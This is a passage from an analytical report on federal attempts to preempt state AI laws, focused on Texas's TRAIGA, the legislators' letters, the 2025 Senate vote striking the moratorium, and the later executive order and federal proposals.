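The Chamber makes a better argument in its letter, which is that companies want to sell one product nationwide and so may design it to satisfy the strictest states. Consumers elsewhere then get a more limited product, even if their own legislature has passed nothing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, raised the same concern when he said "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Texans cannot vote in California, and Capriglione does not address this problem in any of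 his known statements.

The letter's evidence is much weaker. It cites more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in 2025, but most bills never become law. It also reports that 25% of small business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns. That figure comes from a September 2024 report, before most state AI laws took effect, so it is little evidence of the damage those laws would do. Nine local Texas chambers signed the letter, including those of San Antonio and Longview, but no statewide Texas business group did.

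Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves, the IAPP reported. But the European Union has adopted common rules in its AI Act, so Heather's comparison supports a federal AI law and offers little support for banning state laws without one.

State laws cause less trouble when they resemble one another. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said companies could manage the patchwork of state privacy laws because those laws share concepts. He doubted that AI laws would be as similar and thought conflicting state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging". Capriglione's first bill was part of an effort to give states a common template. When he abandoned that template in March 2025, partly to satisfy business critics, he made the Texas law less demanding but also less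 like Colorado's, which added to the patchwork.

Supporters also argued that the United States was in a race with China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." In December, at the signing of Trump's executive order, Cruz said that the winner's values would shape all of AI, the Tribune reported. Capriglione also wanted America to win, but he and the supporters disagreed about how much state laws would slow the country down, and neither side gave an estimate.

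TRAIGA alone probably requires very little of companies, because one that has none of the banned purposes hardly needs to change its product. The patchwork argument works better against a broad law such as Colorado's. Capriglione's "hammer" remark was a fair criticism because the moratorium would have blocked narrow and broad laws alike. Rounds still wanted a national solution, but by 1 July even he called the final text "simply not workable" and said that Senate committees should work out a long-term answer with industry.

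### The Texas law as an argument for a pause

Some critics in Texas used Capriglione's own law, HB 149, to argue for federal preemption. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* calls the law "a cautionary example" of how a modest plan to protect privacy and children can grow into a costly bureaucracy. The group wrote the article after Angela Paxton and 15 other state senators asked Cruz and Cornyn in November 2025 to oppose any new moratorium.

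The article relies on estimates by the state's Legislative Budget Board that HB 149 would cost Texas about $24.9 million over the 2026–27 budget period and $10.2 million a year after that, and would require 20 new state employees. The costs include $4 million a year for outside AI experts to help the attorney general and $3 million a year for the sandbox and related audits.

These costs are a reason to repeal or shrink HB 149, which the Texas legislature can do without Congress. They fall on Texas taxpayers and do not show that the law burdens companies in other states. A moratorium like the 2025 one would probably also have left the sandbox, one of the larger expenses, in place. The article's complaint about "heavy documentation requirements" for developers and deployers fits HB 1709 much better than it fits the enacted law.

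The group's broader concern is that every state will pass its own version of HB 149. The concern is reasonable, but it repeats the patchwork argument and does not depend on the details of the Texas law.

Other conservatives in the state disagreed with Texas Policy Research. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute in Austin, testified for HB 149. He told The Texas Tribune in May 2025 that the bill gave industry the clear rules it had asked for, along with "protection against a litigious hellscape."

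## The state legislators' letters and the Senate vote

Capriglione signed an open letter on AI with legislators from other states in December 2024, about five months before the moratorium appeared in Congress. It is unclear whether he also signed either of the two large letters that state legislators sent to Congress in 2025. No Texas legislator signed a third letter, from June 2026, which opposed a narrower federal proposal.

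| Letter | Signers | Capriglione |
|---|---|---|
| Multistate working group, December 2024 | State legislators from both parties | Signed |
| Joint letter against the moratorium, 2025 | Eight legislators and an academic named as co-authors | Not named |
| To Congress against the moratorium, 3 June 2025 | 260 legislators from all 50 states | Unsettled |
| NCSL to the Senate, June 2025 | NCSL's president and executive committee | Not a personal letter |
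| To Congress on the defense bill, November 2025 | At least 280 legislators from 43 states | Unsettled |
| To Congress on the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 203 legislators from 42 states | Did not sign |

### The working group's letters

The December 2024 letter came from the multistate group in which Capriglione worked with James Maroney of Connecticut. Privacy Daily lists Capriglione among the signers and mentions other Republicans from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana. It was probably the letter, associated with the IAPP, in which 62 legislators from 32 states defended state AI laws in the absence of comprehensive federal rules. Capriglione made much the same case in 2025. But the moratorium did not exist when he signed the letter, so his signature is evidence of a general view rather than of opposition to a particular bill.

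In May 2025 Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland and a member of the group, began asking the Republicans who had signed in December to join a new letter against the House proposal. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues did publish a joint letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. It names as co-authors eight legislators, all Democrats, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Capriglione is not listed, though the list may be incomplete, since it begins with the word "including". This may not be the letter Hester had asked Republicans to join, but if it is, she seems to have recruited none of them.

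A Texas Republican would have had trouble signing the letter from Gonzalez and colleagues. They praised Colorado's AI law, whose approach Capriglione had abandoned two months earlier, and blamed "Big Tech" for the moratorium. But his arguments were closer to theirs than those differences suggest. They argued that the real choice was between state laws and almost no lasting federal law, and they expected years of lawsuits over whether the ban was a proper use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. Capriglione made similar points in June. The letter's signers also overstated the danger, claiming that the moratorium would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation. Even Cantwell expected the moratorium to block only parts of those laws.

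The group continued after the moratorium failed. On the day of the Senate vote, Capriglione, Hester and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, told Privacy Daily that its members would meet the next day to plan their next steps. Priestley said the fight had brought Republican and Democratic state legislators closer together on technology policy.

### The letters to Congress

The largest letter against the moratorium itself went to Congress on 3 June 2025. Its signers included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in the South Dakota Senate. Five advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Transparency Coalition, organized the letter, according to *Bipartisan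 lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers argued that states respond faster than Congress to new harms, and that a ten-year freeze would cut off experiments that might lead to a good federal law.

Signers came from every state, so at least one Texas legislator must have signed, but it is unclear which ones did and whether Capriglione was among them. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* names only Guffey and Larson, so his absence from the article doesn't show whether he was one of the other 258 signers. He clearly opposed the moratorium that day, since he was in Washington criticizing it on a public panel.

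The next letter followed an attempt by Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the US House, to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Despite its headline, MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts only 280 signers by party: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. Since June, the number of Republican signers had fallen by about a fifth, while the number of Democrats had grown by more than a third. The signers came from 43 states this time, so there may have been no Texans among them, and it is again unclear whether Capriglione signed.

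Capriglione did not sign the June 2026 letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published with every signer's name. Texas is one of eight states with no signers, while Vermont has 28. By StateScoop's count, 51 of the 2025 signers signed again. Maroney, Hester and Priestley all signed the 2026 letter. Capriglione was still in office but had decided not to run again. His absence is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because no other Texas legislator signed either.

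### NCSL

NCSL's letters were the institution's rather than Capriglione's own, although he was co-vice chair of its task force on AI. On 24 June 2025, NCSL announced its continued opposition to the moratorium in the names of its president, the Utah Republican Wayne Harper, and its executive committee (NCSL, 2025).

Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* describes what was probably the same letter, addressed to the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The article names Harper and three other legislators among the signers but not Capriglione. As an officer of the task force, he may have influenced NCSL's position on AI, but there is no evidence that he worked on this letter. His senior role in NCSL, which fought the moratorium, does not show that he signed it.

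### Other Texas officials

The best-documented letters from Texas came from state Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, who wrote to Cruz and Cornyn in June 2025, when the Senate was considering the moratorium. The Dallas Express noted that her husband, Attorney General Ken Paxton, was challenging Cornyn for his Senate seat. Her letter did not mention the race, and it put her at odds with Cruz as well.

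In November she wrote to both senators again, with 15 colleagues. The signers were nine Republicans and seven Democrats, according to The Texas Tribune, and made up just over half of the 31-member Texas Senate. They repeated her warning from June and added that states must not have to wait for Washington during a crisis. All 16 were state senators, so the absence of Capriglione, a House member, does not indicate his view of the letter.

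In April 2026, 64 members of the Texas House, led by Republican Shelby Slawson, sent Cornyn and Cruz a letter asking for stronger protections in a federal bill on children's online safety. The Daily Signal quotes their complaint that the US House version dropped a duty of care and added "broad preemption language". It is unclear whether Capriglione signed the letter. The bill was about online safety in general, so his signature would be only weak evidence of his views on AI laws.

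Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton did not join the 40 attorneys general who objected to the moratorium in May 2025. In November, 36 signed a second letter opposing a federal ban, and FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that he was not one of them. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists no signer from Texas. His absence doesn't show that he supported the moratorium, but the legislators who publicly defended TRAIGA did so without him, the one official who could enforce it.

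### The vote of 1 July 2025

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted in the US House for the bill containing the moratorium, wrote on 3 June that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted against the bill because of it. The bill had passed by a single vote, so hers could have defeated it, though party leaders would more likely have removed the section to keep her support.

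According to Raw Story, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, let the provision stay in the bill because Cruz had turned it into a condition for receiving broadband money. Opponents therefore needed a majority to strike it.

Cantwell had been working with Blackburn since at least 18 June, when they held an online discussion with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Blackburn then made her five-year deal with Cruz. On 30 June Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an amendment to remove the whole provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". According to Cantwell's office, Blackburn then approached Cantwell about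 a joint amendment. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, co-sponsored it.

On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment 2814, "To strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence" (record vote 363), according to the official record reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). The Congressional Record lists three cosponsors: the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim, and the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Every senator voted, so both Texans, Cornyn and Cruz, must have voted to strike the section, which was Cruz's own provision.

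The Senate margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. By the night before the vote, Republicans Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had come out against the proposal. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to strike the provision, those four would bring the total to 51, enough to remove it without any other Republican votes. Other Republicans had little reason to go on record for a losing and unpopular measure.

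The same arithmetic casts doubt on Cruz's claim that his deal would have passed easily. With Blackburn on his side, the publicly known votes for striking the provision would have fallen to 50. A tie defeats an amendment, so Cruz might have won, but only if no other Republican defected. Murkowski cosponsored the amendment, which suggests that at least one more was willing to.

Several senators who voted to strike the moratorium still wanted federal control. That same month, Cruz again called for withholding money from states that regulate AI, FOX 4 reports. Rounds still wanted a national solution. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on a "new federal framework", which could also displace some state laws.

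The Senate vote rejected only the moratorium in this bill. Some of the moratorium's opponents outside the Senate also accepted preemption in principle. When the June letter came out, ARI president Brad Carson said there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework.

It is hard to tell how much the letters contributed to the vote. NCSL thanked the Senate for listening to its call, and Cantwell's announcement listed a broad coalition that included 17 Republican governors and the 40 attorneys general. Blackburn mentioned state legislators in her explanation, but also parents and Tennessee's creative community, and the deal she had negotiated was about protections for children and artists. Neither Texas senator was among the four Republicans who had openly opposed the proposal by the eve of the vote.

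### The executive order

After Scalise's attempt to use the defense bill failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, with Cruz standing beside him. The order creates an AI Litigation Task Force under the US attorney general to challenge those laws in court and requires the commerce secretary to review them for conflicts with federal policy. Its threat to broadband money again put in question the $3.3 billion for Texas that Cruz had said in June was safe.

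Carol Alvarado, who leads the Democrats in the Texas Senate, told The Texas Tribune that only Congress can preempt state law. She was right that an order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. But federal lawyers can ask a court to strike down a statute, and agencies can try to attach conditions to grants, so a state may feel pressure long before any judge rules. Angela Paxton worried that the order would discourage legislatures from acting at all.

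TRAIGA would be an awkward first target. Most of its bans on private companies apply only when there is bad intent, which makes the law hard to call onerous. The order also makes an exception for child safety laws, which seems to cover TRAIGA's child-protection bans, though the Tribune found it unclear how the administration would apply the exception. The order has no similar exception for TRAIGA's ban on intentional discrimination.

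Governor Abbott's signing message does not settle how Texas should respond to the executive order. Abbott made his instruction to agencies conditional on federal law prohibiting state enforcement. The order threatens states with lawsuits and lost funding but does not itself prohibit enforcement, so read literally, the condition has not been met. But Abbott's purpose was to protect federal money, which the order puts at risk.

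### TRAIGA in 2026

TRAIGA took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. It is unclear whether the federal task force has acted against the law or whether the Texas attorney general has enforced it.

A lack of public cases would not mean much yet. If the attorney general opened the online complaint form only at the September deadline, the 60-day notice period would have prevented even a complaint filed that day from leading to a lawsuit before the end of October. Companies can also avoid a suit by fixing the problem, so the act could change their behavior without leaving any court record.

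### The next federal proposals

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act was the first of these federal plans to combine preemption with duties for AI developers. Novak reports that they published the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill.

The 203 state legislators objected that the draft would override state protections "without implementing a federal framework" to replace them. That is too strong, because the draft did place new duties on the largest developers. But the legislators had a point about their letter's examples, because those duties dealt with serious risks from advanced models, while the examples were laws against training AI on child abuse material or building systems that discriminate against workers and homebuyers. The draft preempted only laws on model development, so Texas could probably still have used TRAIGA against a landlord who deployed a discriminatory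 screening tool, but perhaps not against the company that built it.

ARI assembled this letter too, a year after Carson said he was open to targeted preemption. The draft partly met his conditions, but ARI evidently thought it fell short.

The argument over presidential power continued in late November 2026. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since the executive order, maintained that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could do so by statute, but by early December it had not passed a law that generally preempted them.
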